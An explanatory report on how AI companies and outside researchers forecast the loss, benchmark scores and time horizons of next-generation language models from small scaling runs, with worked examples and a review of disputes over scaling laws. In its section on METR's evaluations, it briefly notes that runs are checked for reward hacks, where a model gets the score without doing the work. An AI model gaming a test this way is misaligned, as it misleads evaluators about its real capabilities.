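# Predicting next-generation model capabilities from internal scaling experiments

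## Training runs, scaling experiments and the order in which a model is built

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It reads text as tokens (short words, or pieces of longer ones) and, at each position, outputs a probability for every token that could come next. These probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are numbers adjusted during training. A big model can have hundreds of billions of them. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the largest models. One large training run costs too much to repeat until it comes out right, so their researchers first train much smaller models, learn how the results change with size, and extrapolate. A set of these smaller runs at increasing sizes is called a scaling experiment, and the formula researchers fit to the results is called a scaling law.

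Governments, investors and safety researchers would also like to know how capable the next models will be. The companies hold most of the evidence.

### Loss, compute and power laws

In pretraining, a model predicts each next token in a very large body of text and code. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm called the optimiser slightly adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the tokens that actually came next. GPT-4, released in March 2023, was trained this way on public internet data and data that OpenAI had licensed, according to the company's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023).

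Researchers score a model's predictions by their loss, which for a single token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually followed. A probability of 1 gives a loss of zero, and a probability of 1/4 gives a loss of ln 4, or about 1.39. Researchers then average the loss over text the model did not train on, and a lower average is better. Small changes in this average mean more than they seem to. For example, a fall from 2.0 to 1.9 raises the typical probability on the right token from 13.5% to 15%.

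Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into training. For pretraining, a standard approximation is

C = 6ND

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from counting. Applying one parameter to one token takes a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four operations more. So a model with 100 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens needs 6 × 10¹¹ × 2×10¹² = 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A test run with a thousandth of that compute could have about 3.2 billion parameters and 63 billion tokens, and ten of these together would use 1% of the compute of the big run.

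Many recent models send each token through only part of the network, and N then counts only the parameters used for each token. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B has 235 billion parameters but uses 22 billion per token. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI development, estimates the model's training compute at 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which corresponds to roughly 36 trillion tokens under the formula.

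Loss falls with compute in a way that is close to a power law, in which multiplying one quantity by a fixed factor always multiplies the other by a fixed factor. For GPT-4, OpenAI used the form L(C) = aC^b + c, where L is loss, C is compute and b is negative. The constant c is the irreducible loss, which the curve approaches but never falls below. If b were −0.05, a value made up for illustration, every tenfold increase in compute would cut the part of the loss above c by about 11%, and a thousandfold increase would cut it by about 29%. This regularity makes extrapolation possible, and OpenAI used it to forecast GPT-4's final loss from runs with thousands of times less compute.

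### From small runs to release

Work on a new model begins with small experiments. Staff vary the architecture, the data mix or the optimiser settings, and compare whole scaling curves where they can, since a change that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one. They use the results to choose a recipe, which combines these settings with a plan for the later training stages. A model trained with a better recipe reaches the same capability with less compute.

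Outsiders see very little of this process. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, architecture, hardware, training compute and dataset construction, citing competition and safety. When a company publishes a model's weights (its parameters), anyone can count them, which makes estimates of training compute much more reliable. Epoch AI labels its compute estimate for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b "confident" and its estimate for the closed GPT-5 "speculative".

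The large pretraining run comes next. Staff watch the loss fall, compare it with the forecast, and save checkpoints, versions of the unfinished model that they can test during the run. The company can keep the run secret. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three Anthropic models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, that finished training in July, August–September and September–October 2026. All three were unreleased when METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, described them on 5 November.

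A freshly pretrained model continues documents and is not yet a good assistant. Post-training, which follows, consists of fine-tuning on example answers and then reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, people or automatic checks score them, and the optimiser makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Post-training had little effect on GPT-4's raw ability. OpenAI tested the model on multiple-choice exam questions before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback and found no difference on average. In 2023, a good forecast of the pretrained model would therefore mostly predict the exam results. This changed with reasoning models, which are trained by reinforcement learning to write out long chains of thought before they answer. OpenAI released the first ones, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. A forecast that covers only pretraining misses what these models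 gain from reinforcement learning.

METR needs at least one to two weeks to run one of its tests on a model, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Staff pick the software that gives the model its tools and tune it on a small set of tasks. They then launch six runs on each task in a larger set, about a thousand runs in all, and check the results for reward hacks, runs in which the model got the score without doing the work. METR sometimes tests models before release, but it publishes a result only once the model is public. A company's own staff can read their scores at once and can test checkpoints long before there is a finished product.

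Before or alongside release, the company's employees use the model for their own work. They learn things that no test set covers, though their impressions are an unreliable measure. The Indian Express reports that in informal Slack polls and interviews, Anthropic employees with access to its most capable internal model put their productivity at around 12 times its unaided level. METR estimated that the company's overall pace of model progress was about double that of a year earlier.

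At release, the public gets the model, its price and a set of documents. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026) has sections on training data, internal deployment and tests of biological, cyber and AI self-improvement capabilities. Independent testers can then start work in earnest, which may be weeks or months after the developer's staff did.

### Benchmarks, the ECI and the time horizon

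Loss does not show whether a model can fix a bug or pass an exam, so researchers measure such abilities with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark is useful only for a short time, because once the best models get nearly everything right, it no longer shows which is better.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a way around this problem. Epoch AI combines each model's scores on at least four benchmarks, from a pool of more than three dozen, into one number. According to Globaia, a site that charts the index, the fit estimates each benchmark's difficulty using models that were tested on several benchmarks. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between scores are meaningful. Epoch refits the whole index as new results arrive, which can change earlier scores by a few points.

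The best public score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026. Models without reasoning training had improved by 6 points a year. An earlier Epoch analysis dated the acceleration to April 2024 and put the later pace at about 15 points a year, so the speed is better established than the date. The claim that reasoning models caused the acceleration is partly an inference from timing, but two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek allow a cleaner comparison. DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 on the same pretrained base as its V3 and released the two less than a month apart. V3 scores 133 and R1 scores 140, so post-training alone produced a gain equal to about half a year of progress at the current rate.

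Epoch's trend line also offers a small test of extrapolation from public data. Fitted to record-holders up to June 2026, it gave a score of 165.3 for 3 September, with a 90% range of 162 to 171. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra, which came out that month, scored 166. The estimate was close, but the range was wide, since nine points is more than seven months of progress. A single score also doesn't show how a model's performance varies by domain. Astra scored 170 on the mathematics benchmarks but 164 on software engineering, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had 167.

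METR found that scores on Anthropic's own version of the index, which includes unreleased models, have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). This does not necessarily contradict Epoch's linear trend, which covers record-holding public models from all companies.

METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes 50% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do most of the tasks and averages the times of their successful attempts. It then runs the model on the same tasks, fits a curve of success probability against human time, and finds the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

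A two-hour time horizon refers to how long tasks take a human, and the model usually works several times faster. People often mistake the horizon for the model's own working time, or assume that the model has an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it always succeeded on around a third, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. The human times are also based on people new to the project, who are slower than someone who knows the code.

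*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's time horizon measure and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. The current doubling time is about four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which gives that figure for the plot before its latest revision. By spring 2026 the best models were too capable for the test to measure well, and METR warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's revision on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), adding far longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America reports that the exponential trend continues for some capabilities, but that models remain weaker on tasks that need judgment.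 For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful.

The doubling time is more reliable than any single horizon estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in human completion times through the whole calculation. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variant, whereas a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. However, a steady doubling time need not reflect steady underlying progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks hardly get harder for AI between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold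 increases.

Both measures also lean towards clean tasks with checkable answers. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google, that horizons on real work are far shorter and are growing more slowly than the METR trend implies. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the ECI, met the standard for an employee. Forecasts of either measure are still useful, but they predict test performance, and performance on real work may lag well behind.

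### Why "generation" is a loose unit

"Next generation" here means the successor to a company's current flagship model. A new whole number in the GPT series used to suggest a large jump in compute, but Epoch AI's estimates show that it no longer does.

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Confidence | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | likely | 126 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | likely | 142 |
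| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | speculative | 147 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | speculative | 150 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | likely | 148 |

By these figures, GPT-5 took only about three times as much compute as GPT-4. xAI's Grok 4 took more than seven times as much as GPT-5 and scored lower. Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, beat GPT-4 by 22 points with little more than a quarter of the compute. The speculative entries could be far off, but only an enormous error would restore a close link between compute and score.

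Model names are no better a guide to capability. GPT-5.1 scored no higher than GPT-5. The point releases from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 Sol added about 11 points in total over eleven months, while the step from Sol to GPT-6 Astra added 4, despite the new whole number. So "two generations ahead" could mean a few months or a few years. A forecast is easier to judge if it specifies a date, an amount of compute or a score.

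### What is known when, and by whom

Before a large run starts, a company can know its compute budget, its recipe and a predicted loss. It can measure benchmark scores and time horizon only once there is a model to test, and establishing how useful the model is in real work takes longer still. The company decides how much of this to make public. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic provided benchmark scores of unreleased models, its own estimates of progress and interviews with its researchers, according to a post by co-founder Sam McCandlish reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers go faster.

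To evaluate any claim to predict the capabilities of a company's next model, we need to ask what the company knows before it trains the model, what it can learn only by testing it, and how much of either is private.

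## Predicting the loss of a large run from small runs

Companies can predict a planned model's loss better than almost anything else about it. The best-known example is OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4, which succeeded but covered much less than the model's overall capability.

### The GPT-4 forecast

OpenAI trained a series of small models by the same method as GPT-4, each with at most 1/10,000 of its compute. It fitted the curve L(C) = aC^b + c to their final losses, where c is the irreducible loss, and extended the curve to GPT-4's compute. It made the forecast shortly after the GPT-4 run started, without using any partial results from the run. GPT-4's final loss was close to the curve. OpenAI calls the accuracy high but shows the result only in a plot, without reporting a numerical error.

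OpenAI tested the model on its internal codebase, which was convenient because it is large and GPT-4 had not trained on it, so the model couldn't lower its loss by memorising the text. OpenAI chose to forecast loss because it is less noisy than other measures across different amounts of compute.

The forecast mainly tested whether the training software and optimisation methods OpenAI had built would behave the same way at every size, as it expected. A loss well above the curve would have pointed to a fault that had not appeared in the small runs, such as a setting that stops working in a large model. The result is good evidence that OpenAI's methods worked across four orders of magnitude of compute.

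OpenAI's loss forecast is weak evidence for any broader claim about prediction. OpenAI needed a separate method to forecast scores on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. It had also settled the recipe and the compute budget by the time it made the forecast, and anyone forecasting a year earlier would have had to guess both. The forecast is also a single case, which OpenAI published after it knew the result.

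### Tune, fit, extrapolate

Researchers begin by choosing the sizes of the small runs and the number of training tokens for each. They then tune the hyperparameters, the settings that the optimiser does not learn. Two important ones are the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters, and the batch size, the number of tokens used for each update. The learning rate usually climbs during a warm-up period and then decays. The best values depend on the size of the model, so researchers try many combinations at each size and keep the run with the lowest loss. A scaling law describes the lowest loss attainable with a given amount of compute, so a badly tuned run lies above the curve and distorts the fit.

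The most popular formula for the fit is the one that Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, applied to more than 400 models at DeepMind:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss, which exists because even a perfect predictor can't be certain which word a writer will choose next. The second term is the loss added by having a finite number of parameters, and the third is the loss added by training on finite data. A search algorithm looks for the five constants that bring the formula closest to the measured losses. It can get stuck on a mediocre solution, so Hoffmann and colleagues started it from 4,500 points and kept the best result: E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. They also gave outliers less weight, because otherwise the formula followed the smallest runs too closely and predicted larger ones badly.

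To extrapolate, researchers must decide how to split the compute of the large run between parameters and tokens. With C = 6ND fixed, the loss is lowest where

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

At this point, the decrease in loss from a slightly larger model equals the increase from having less data. Solving for N gives N ∝ C^(β/(α+β)), and substituting this into the formula makes the loss above E proportional to C^(−αβ/(α+β)). With the constants above, the exponent is −(0.34 × 0.28)/0.62, or −0.154. The formula then has the same form as the one OpenAI used, with b = −0.154, and every tenfold increase in compute removes about 30% of the loss above E.

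### Why two famous laws disagreed

Two years before Hoffmann's paper, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that loss was proportional to about C^−0.05 (*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, 2020). Their formula had no term for irreducible loss. They knew the curve must flatten eventually, but they saw no sign of flattening in their data.

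The two groups also gave conflicting advice on how to divide compute between model size and training tokens. Kaplan and colleagues found that the best model size grows with compute C as C^0.73, while Hoffmann and colleagues found that it grows as about C^0.5. With ten times the compute, the first law implies a model about 5.5 times larger and only 1.8 times as many tokens, while the second implies increasing both by a factor of about 3.2.

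Developers followed the first law for a while. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, but each was trained on only 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues then used Gopher's compute budget to train Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks. One of the three methods they used to choose the model size and token count relied on small runs of at most 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, so Chinchilla used almost 200 times as much compute as the largest of those runs.

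Kaplan and colleagues had not been careless, and their trends held over more than six orders of magnitude. So what went wrong? Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced the Kaplan result and then corrected its setup one step at a time, using more than 900 training runs in all. The exponent for the best model size fell from close to Kaplan's original estimate of 0.88 (which Kaplan and colleagues had themselves adjusted to 0.73) to Hoffmann's 0.5:

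| Change to the setup | Exponent |
|---|---|
| Kaplan-style setup | 0.835 |
| Count the compute of the last layer | 0.706 |
| Shorten the warm-up for small models | 0.602 |
| Match learning-rate decay to the length of each run | 0.571 |
| Tune the optimiser settings for each size, with no decay | 0.497 |

The original choices caused the largest errors in the smallest models. Leaving out the last layer, which produces the token probabilities, understates compute by roughly 10% in the larger models but by roughly 90% in the smallest. The warm-up lasted 1.57 billion tokens regardless of model size, which for some small models was longer than the best length for the whole run. With a batch of half a million tokens, small models received only a few hundred weight updates. Because these errors shrink as models grow, they change the slope of the fitted line and therefore the loss it predicts for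 the large run. Hoffmann and colleagues had attributed the error to the decay schedule, but correcting the schedule moved the exponent by only 0.03.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached a similar answer mostly by algebra. They took Hoffmann's formula, left out the embedding parameters (which turn each token into a list of numbers), as Kaplan and colleagues had done, and simulated models of the sizes in Kaplan's study. A power law fitted to the simulated data had an exponent of 0.74 to 0.78. The true relationship at these sizes was only approximately a power law, so extending a straight line fitted to small runs can give misleading predictions. Hoffmann and colleagues also noticed some curvature in their own results and warned that projections from very small models differ from projections from larger ones.

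Hoffmann and colleagues' advice on splitting compute between model size and data has held up well. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) deliberately introduced errors into the model sizes and found that the key results withstood sizable errors, though systematic ones did more harm. Getting the split somewhat wrong also raises the loss only slightly. If a model with the best split has a loss of 0.20 above E, Hoffmann's formula implies that doubling its size and halving its data adds less than 0.005.

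The predicted level of loss is less certain. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, partially reconstructed Hoffmann's data and could not recover the published constants. According to Pearce and Song, who worked with both versions, the irreducible loss is 1.82 in the new fit instead of 1.69. For Chinchilla's own size and data, the original constants give a loss of 1.92 and the new ones give 1.97. A tenfold increase in compute at that point would reduce the loss by roughly the same amount as this gap, even though the two fits use largely the same runs.

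### Tuning, and carrying settings to the large run

The large run also needs hyperparameters, but trying hundreds of settings on it would take too much compute. In 2021, Greg Yang and colleagues proposed a method now called hyperparameter transfer. It rescales a model's initial parameters and learning rates according to its width, so that the best settings for a small model are also the best for a large one. Staff can then tune the small model and use the same settings for the large run.

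Another approach is to fit scaling laws to the hyperparameters. Porian and colleagues found the best learning rate and batch size for models with 5 million to 108 million parameters, fitted a power law to each, and ran a further check at 220 million.

*Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) suggests that such different methods both work reasonably well because large models are less sensitive to their settings. The team, from Meta and New York University, trained models with random settings and counted how many came within 0.1 bits per character of the best attainable loss. The share was 7.9% for models with 4 million parameters and 28.1% for models with 134 million. The small models that are hardest to tune also take the least compute to train. If data grows in proportion to model size, one run with a billion parameters takes as much compute as 65,536 runs with 4 million.

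Their main experiment shows how much depends on this tuning. They fitted scaling laws to models of 4 million to 34 million parameters and tested the predictions at 268 million. With 4 random settings per size, no law was visible. With 16, the results were still too noisy for a reliable fit. With 64, a law appeared but extrapolated poorly, and it became accurate only with 256. A researcher who stopped at 4 might conclude that small models don't follow scaling laws.

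A team can get the size of its next model right and its loss wrong, or the reverse, because some choices of method affect one prediction much more than the other. Learning-rate decay barely affected the best split of compute between model size and data in Porian's experiments, but in Lourie's it cut the squared error of the predicted loss by 98%. The way of counting parameters strongly affected the split, yet Lourie and colleagues obtained a reasonable loss curve with each of six ways of counting.

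The figure of 256 settings does not apply directly to a frontier company. A run with 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute, as estimated by Epoch AI, would use 2.1 × 10²¹ FLOP, enough to train a model with about 4 billion parameters on 20 tokens per parameter. A model of this size should be far easier to tune than Lourie's smallest ones, but each attempt takes far more compute.

### A small error in the irreducible loss

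Even with perfect tuning, the forecast depends on the irreducible loss, which nobody can measure directly. Suppose that the true irreducible loss is 1.69 and the exponent is −0.154, as in Hoffmann's fit, and that the planned model's final loss will be 1.89, which is 0.20 above the irreducible level. A team that doesn't know these values trains two small models, with 1/10,000 and 1/1,000 of the target compute, and measures losses of 2.52 and 2.27.

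Two runs can't determine three constants, so the team assumes one of them, an irreducible loss of 1.60. Subtracting this from the two runs' losses leaves 0.92 and 0.67, so the tenfold increase in compute has apparently multiplied the reducible part by 0.73. The target is three more tenfold increases away, so the team calculates 0.67 × 0.73³ = 0.26, adds 1.60 and forecasts a loss of 1.86.

| Share of target compute | True loss | Curve with irreducible loss of 1.60 | Curve with no irreducible loss |
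|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100,000 | 2.87 | 2.85 | 2.79 |
| 1/10,000 | 2.52 | 2.52 | 2.52 |
| 1/1,000 | 2.27 | 2.27 | 2.27 |
| 1 (the target) | 1.89 | 1.86 | 1.67 |

The forecast is off by 0.03, which is less than 2% of the loss. But a tenfold increase in compute from the target would lower the loss by only 0.06, so the error is half the improvement from that increase. The real model would need nearly three times the planned compute to reach the forecast loss. An error this size would be hard to see on most plots, which is why the missing error figure for GPT-4 matters.

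A curve with no irreducible loss, like Kaplan's, does much worse. It forecasts 1.67, which no amount of compute could reach.

In practice, teams train more than two small models and estimate the irreducible loss from the curvature. This estimate is sensitive to small errors in the measured losses, as the first row of the table shows. A third run, at 1/100,000 of the target, would have a true loss of 2.87, while the curve with the wrong irreducible loss predicts 2.85. The difference before rounding is 0.014, or half a percent. If poor tuning or chance shifts the measured loss by that much, the team can't detect the mistake from the third run.

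Lourie and colleagues found the same problem in real data. They repeated their fit on independent samples, each with 128 runs at 4, 8, 17 and 34 million parameters. The curves agreed near the data, but their estimates of the irreducible loss varied widely. This can change which recipe looks better. The team compared two places to put a network's normalisation layers, which keep its internal numbers in a steady range. When they fitted a separate irreducible loss for each design, the one that did worse in the experiments appeared to overtake the other at large scale, but it never did when they fitted a single shared value. The team trusted the comparison near the data and chose the design that did better there.

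In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) measured how much predictions can differ between curves that fit the same data equally well. They fitted Hoffmann's formula in the standard way to each of four published sets of training runs, including those for Meta's Llama 3, then searched for other constants that matched the data at least as well. At 300 times the largest training compute in each set, the most optimistic and most pessimistic of these curves differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute they predicted for the same loss.

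Part of this spread came from a poor search for the constants. The standard procedure's fitting error was 2% to 180% above the true minimum. But better optimisation doesn't always solve the problem. On synthetic data, Mlodozeniec and Frei found two curves within 1% of the best possible fit that differed by a factor of 75.

These factors sound worse than they are, because they compare the most extreme curves, and because the curve is so flat near the irreducible loss that a tiny gap in loss corresponds to a large gap in compute. OpenAI's formula also left less room for disagreement, since it had three constants to fit and Hoffmann's has five. Yet OpenAI extrapolated by a factor of at least 10,000. Its success suggests that a company with a consistent recipe and well-tuned runs can do much better than the worst case, though one success isn't enough to tell how often.

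### How much outsiders can copy

Anyone can use the published method and Hoffmann's formula, but the constants for a company's current recipe are private. Published constants are a poor substitute. Kaplan and colleagues point out that some of theirs depend on the vocabulary and how the text is split into tokens, and so have no fundamental meaning.

Published studies are also hard to check. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling. Of these, 45 gave a quantified scaling law, but only 28 described how they fitted the curve, 19 provided analysis code, and 17 provided scores or checkpoints. Among the papers that reported their number of data points, most used fewer than 50. Only 13 papers trained a model with more than 2 billion parameters.

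The survey by Li and colleagues mainly found that most scaling law papers omit details that someone would need in order to try reproducing their results. Researchers sometimes cite it as showing that many scaling laws can't be reproduced, which is a stronger claim. The clearest failed reproduction in the survey is Besiroglu and colleagues' attempt to recover Hoffmann's constants. The survey also found no consensus on how far beyond the data a scaling law stays accurate.

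A company avoids much of this trouble because it has its own code, logs and test text, so it can forecast loss much better than outsiders can. These forecasts are mostly useful for running the project, such as choosing a recipe, setting the model's size and noticing when training goes wrong. An outsider who learned that the next model would reach a loss of 1.89 on a private codebase would still know little about what the model could do.

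### New data, new architectures and unstable runs

A scaling law describes the training recipe it was fitted to. When a company changes the data mix, both the constants and the exponents can change, so researchers need to redo the small runs on the new mix. Even the new runs may not be enough if the large run has too little of its best data and passes over that data several times. A small run on the same data finishes before repeating any of it, so it can't show how repetition affects the loss unless the researchers shrink its dataset too. Li and colleagues cite several studies in which models trained on repeated data scaled differently.

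The best split of compute between model size and training data depends less on the dataset. Hoffmann and colleagues repeated part of their analysis on two datasets and found that the exponent for model size was 0.50 on web text and 0.53 on GitHub code.

New architectures are harder to generalise about. If a new design lowers the loss by the same amount at every size, a few small runs are enough to correct the forecast. But if it changes how quickly loss falls as models grow, its advantage may be smaller or larger at the target size than in small models. The studies in Li's survey disagree about which is typical. In models that send each token through only some of their parts, known as experts, the benefit of adding experts diminishes as the models grow, so a company that extrapolated from small models alone would overestimate it.

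A forecast can also fail when the recipe stays the same but the ratio of tokens to parameters changes. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) reports how well laws fitted to runs at a single ratio predicted runs at other ratios. On a scale where 1 is a perfect prediction, Hoffmann's formula averaged 0.78 and Kaplan's 0.50. The ratio varies widely in practice. Chinchilla had 20 training tokens per parameter, while Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B had about 1,600 for each parameter it uses per token. Companies have a reason to choose such high ratios, since smaller models are cheaper to run. To forecast these models well, they need small runs at several ratios.

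Finally, the large run can go wrong in ways that small runs may not show and the formula doesn't account for. Sometimes the loss jumps during training and recovers slowly or not at all, and a hardware or software fault can make every later step less effective without anyone noticing. OpenAI says only that power laws approximate the final loss of "properly-trained" models. Staff can use the forecast to detect problems by investigating when the loss stays above the expected curve, but if the forecast is too low, they may investigate a fault that doesn't exist. In the invented example, a team that had forecast 1.86 and got 1.89 might spend weeks looking for a fault in a run that had gone perfectly.

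## Turning a loss forecast into a benchmark forecast

A company needs a second formula to turn a loss forecast into a benchmark score, and it is harder to fit than the formula for loss. Accuracy counts each answer as right or wrong, so it misses a lot of gradual improvement and depends a lot on luck. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) compared models with 153 million to 1.5 billion parameters and found benchmark results much noisier than loss. Accuracy on a single task varied considerably from one checkpoint to the next, especially in small models, which are the ones a forecaster has. On hard benchmarks, small models may do no better than guessing.

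### GPT-4's HumanEval forecast

OpenAI dealt with this by measuring small chances of success. HumanEval asks a model to write Python functions, and the pass rate on a problem is the share of attempts that work. Pass rates roughly followed the formula

−mean(ln pass rate) = αC^(−k)

where the mean is over a group of problems, C is training compute, and α and k are positive constants. The left side works like a loss, with the probability of solving a problem in place of the probability of the next token. It falls towards zero as pass rates approach 100%.

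The formula averages logarithms, so hard problems count heavily. If two problems have pass rates of 1% and 81%, their average pass rate is 41%, but averaging the logarithms and converting back gives 9%. A forecast on this scale therefore doesn't translate directly into the usual benchmark score, which was 67% for GPT-4.

OpenAI fitted the formula to models trained with at most 1/1,000 of GPT-4's compute, a shorter extrapolation than the factor of 10,000 in its loss forecast. It used only problems that every model in the fit solved at least once in a large number of attempts. It excluded the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. The forecast for the third-easiest group was very accurate, and four of the others were almost as good. The main exception was the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than forecast. OpenAI doesn't explain why,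 but part of the reason may be that the formula allows pass rates to rise to 100%, while real models still occasionally fail on easy problems.

OpenAI recorded these forecasts before training finished, using only information from before the run, which makes them better evidence than a curve drawn afterwards. As with the loss forecast, though, OpenAI published them only with the results and gave no error figure. It also left out k and plotted only one of the six groups.

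The forecast depends heavily on k. Suppose a model with 1/1,000 of the target compute has a typical pass rate of 10%, so the left side of the formula is −ln 0.10 = 2.30. If k is 0.20, a thousandfold increase in compute multiplies this by 1,000^(−0.20), or 0.25. The result is 0.58, a pass rate of 56%. If k is 0.15, the same steps give 0.82, a pass rate of 44%.

| Share of target compute | Pass rate if k = 0.20 | Pass rate if k = 0.15 |
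|---|---|---|
| 1/100,000 | 0.3% | 1.0% |
| 1/10,000 | 2.6% | 3.9% |
| 1/1,000 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 (the target) | 56% | 44% |

The team has to use the smaller models in the first two rows to find out which k is right. At 1/100,000 of the compute, it should expect about three or ten successes in a thousand attempts, depending on k, and it can measure that difference if it makes enough attempts. On the hardest problems it might see no successes, and it can't include those problems in the average because the logarithm of zero is undefined.

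### Two steps, through the loss on correct answers

Since then, the usual method has had two steps, according to *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025). Researchers first predict a model's task loss, which is its loss on the correct answers to the benchmark's questions. They then convert the task loss into accuracy with a second curve, fitted to models for which they have both numbers.

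Task loss is useful because it improves long before accuracy does. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer et al., 2025) describes a model that never beat guessing on ARC-Challenge, a set of grade-school science questions, even though the model's loss on the correct answers followed a smooth curve throughout training.

The second curve is usually S-shaped:

accuracy = b + a/(1 + e^(s(L − L₀)))

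L is the task loss and b is the score from guessing. The highest possible score is a + b, L₀ is the loss at which the score is halfway between b and a + b, and s sets how steep the curve is.

Meta used the two-step method in 2024 to forecast Llama 3's results on multiple-choice tests, including ARC-Challenge. Gadre and colleagues (2024) used loss on general text instead of task loss and averaged results over many benchmarks. The logarithm of the average error rate fell almost linearly with loss. Bhagia and colleagues (2024) applied the two-step method to multiple-choice questions using "model ladders", short series of small models that stand in for the large one. On such questions, researchers can compare the probabilities a model gives to each option. The choice of loss is much less obvious for programming tasks or free-form answers.

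The method's weakness is that a small error in the loss forecast can become a large error in the score forecast. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a test has four options per question, so b = 0.25 and a = 0.75, and that L₀ = 0.80 and s = 10. A model with a task loss of 0.80 scores 62.5%. If the team forecasts a loss of 0.83 instead, it expects a score of 57%, so an error of 0.03 in loss produces an error of more than five points in the score. At a loss of 1.30, where the small models might be, the same 0.03 would change the score by only about a tenth of a point. The team can therefore learn very little from the small models about where the curve turns upwards or how steep it gets.

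### Straight from compute to accuracy

Krajewski's team, at Apple, cut out the middle step and fitted accuracy directly to compute:

−ln Q = A/C^α

Q is the benchmark score after a correction for guessing, which in the invented four-option test would turn 62.5% into 50%. The formula is nearly the same as OpenAI's, but it takes the logarithm of the average score instead of averaging the logarithms for each problem. Researchers can therefore use ordinary benchmark results without running thousands of attempts at each problem.

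Krajewski and colleagues trained models with up to 17 billion parameters on a fixed mix of web text, code and mathematics. They fitted the formula to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and tested it on runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The error averaged 2.0 percentage points over twelve benchmarks, ranging from 0.5 on SciQ (science questions) to 5.6 on GSM8K (grade-school maths problems). In a separate comparison, the direct formula had an average error of 1.5 points, while two versions of the two-step method had average errors of 4.4 and 4.7. The team attributes this gap to errors compounding across the two steps.

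These are good results over a small increase in compute. In the HumanEval example, the two values of k gave forecasts 12 points apart after a thousandfold increase in compute. After a 6.7-fold increase, they would give 21% and 18%, three points apart. A company can't learn from such a short test whether the formula would hold over the range that OpenAI covered with GPT-4.

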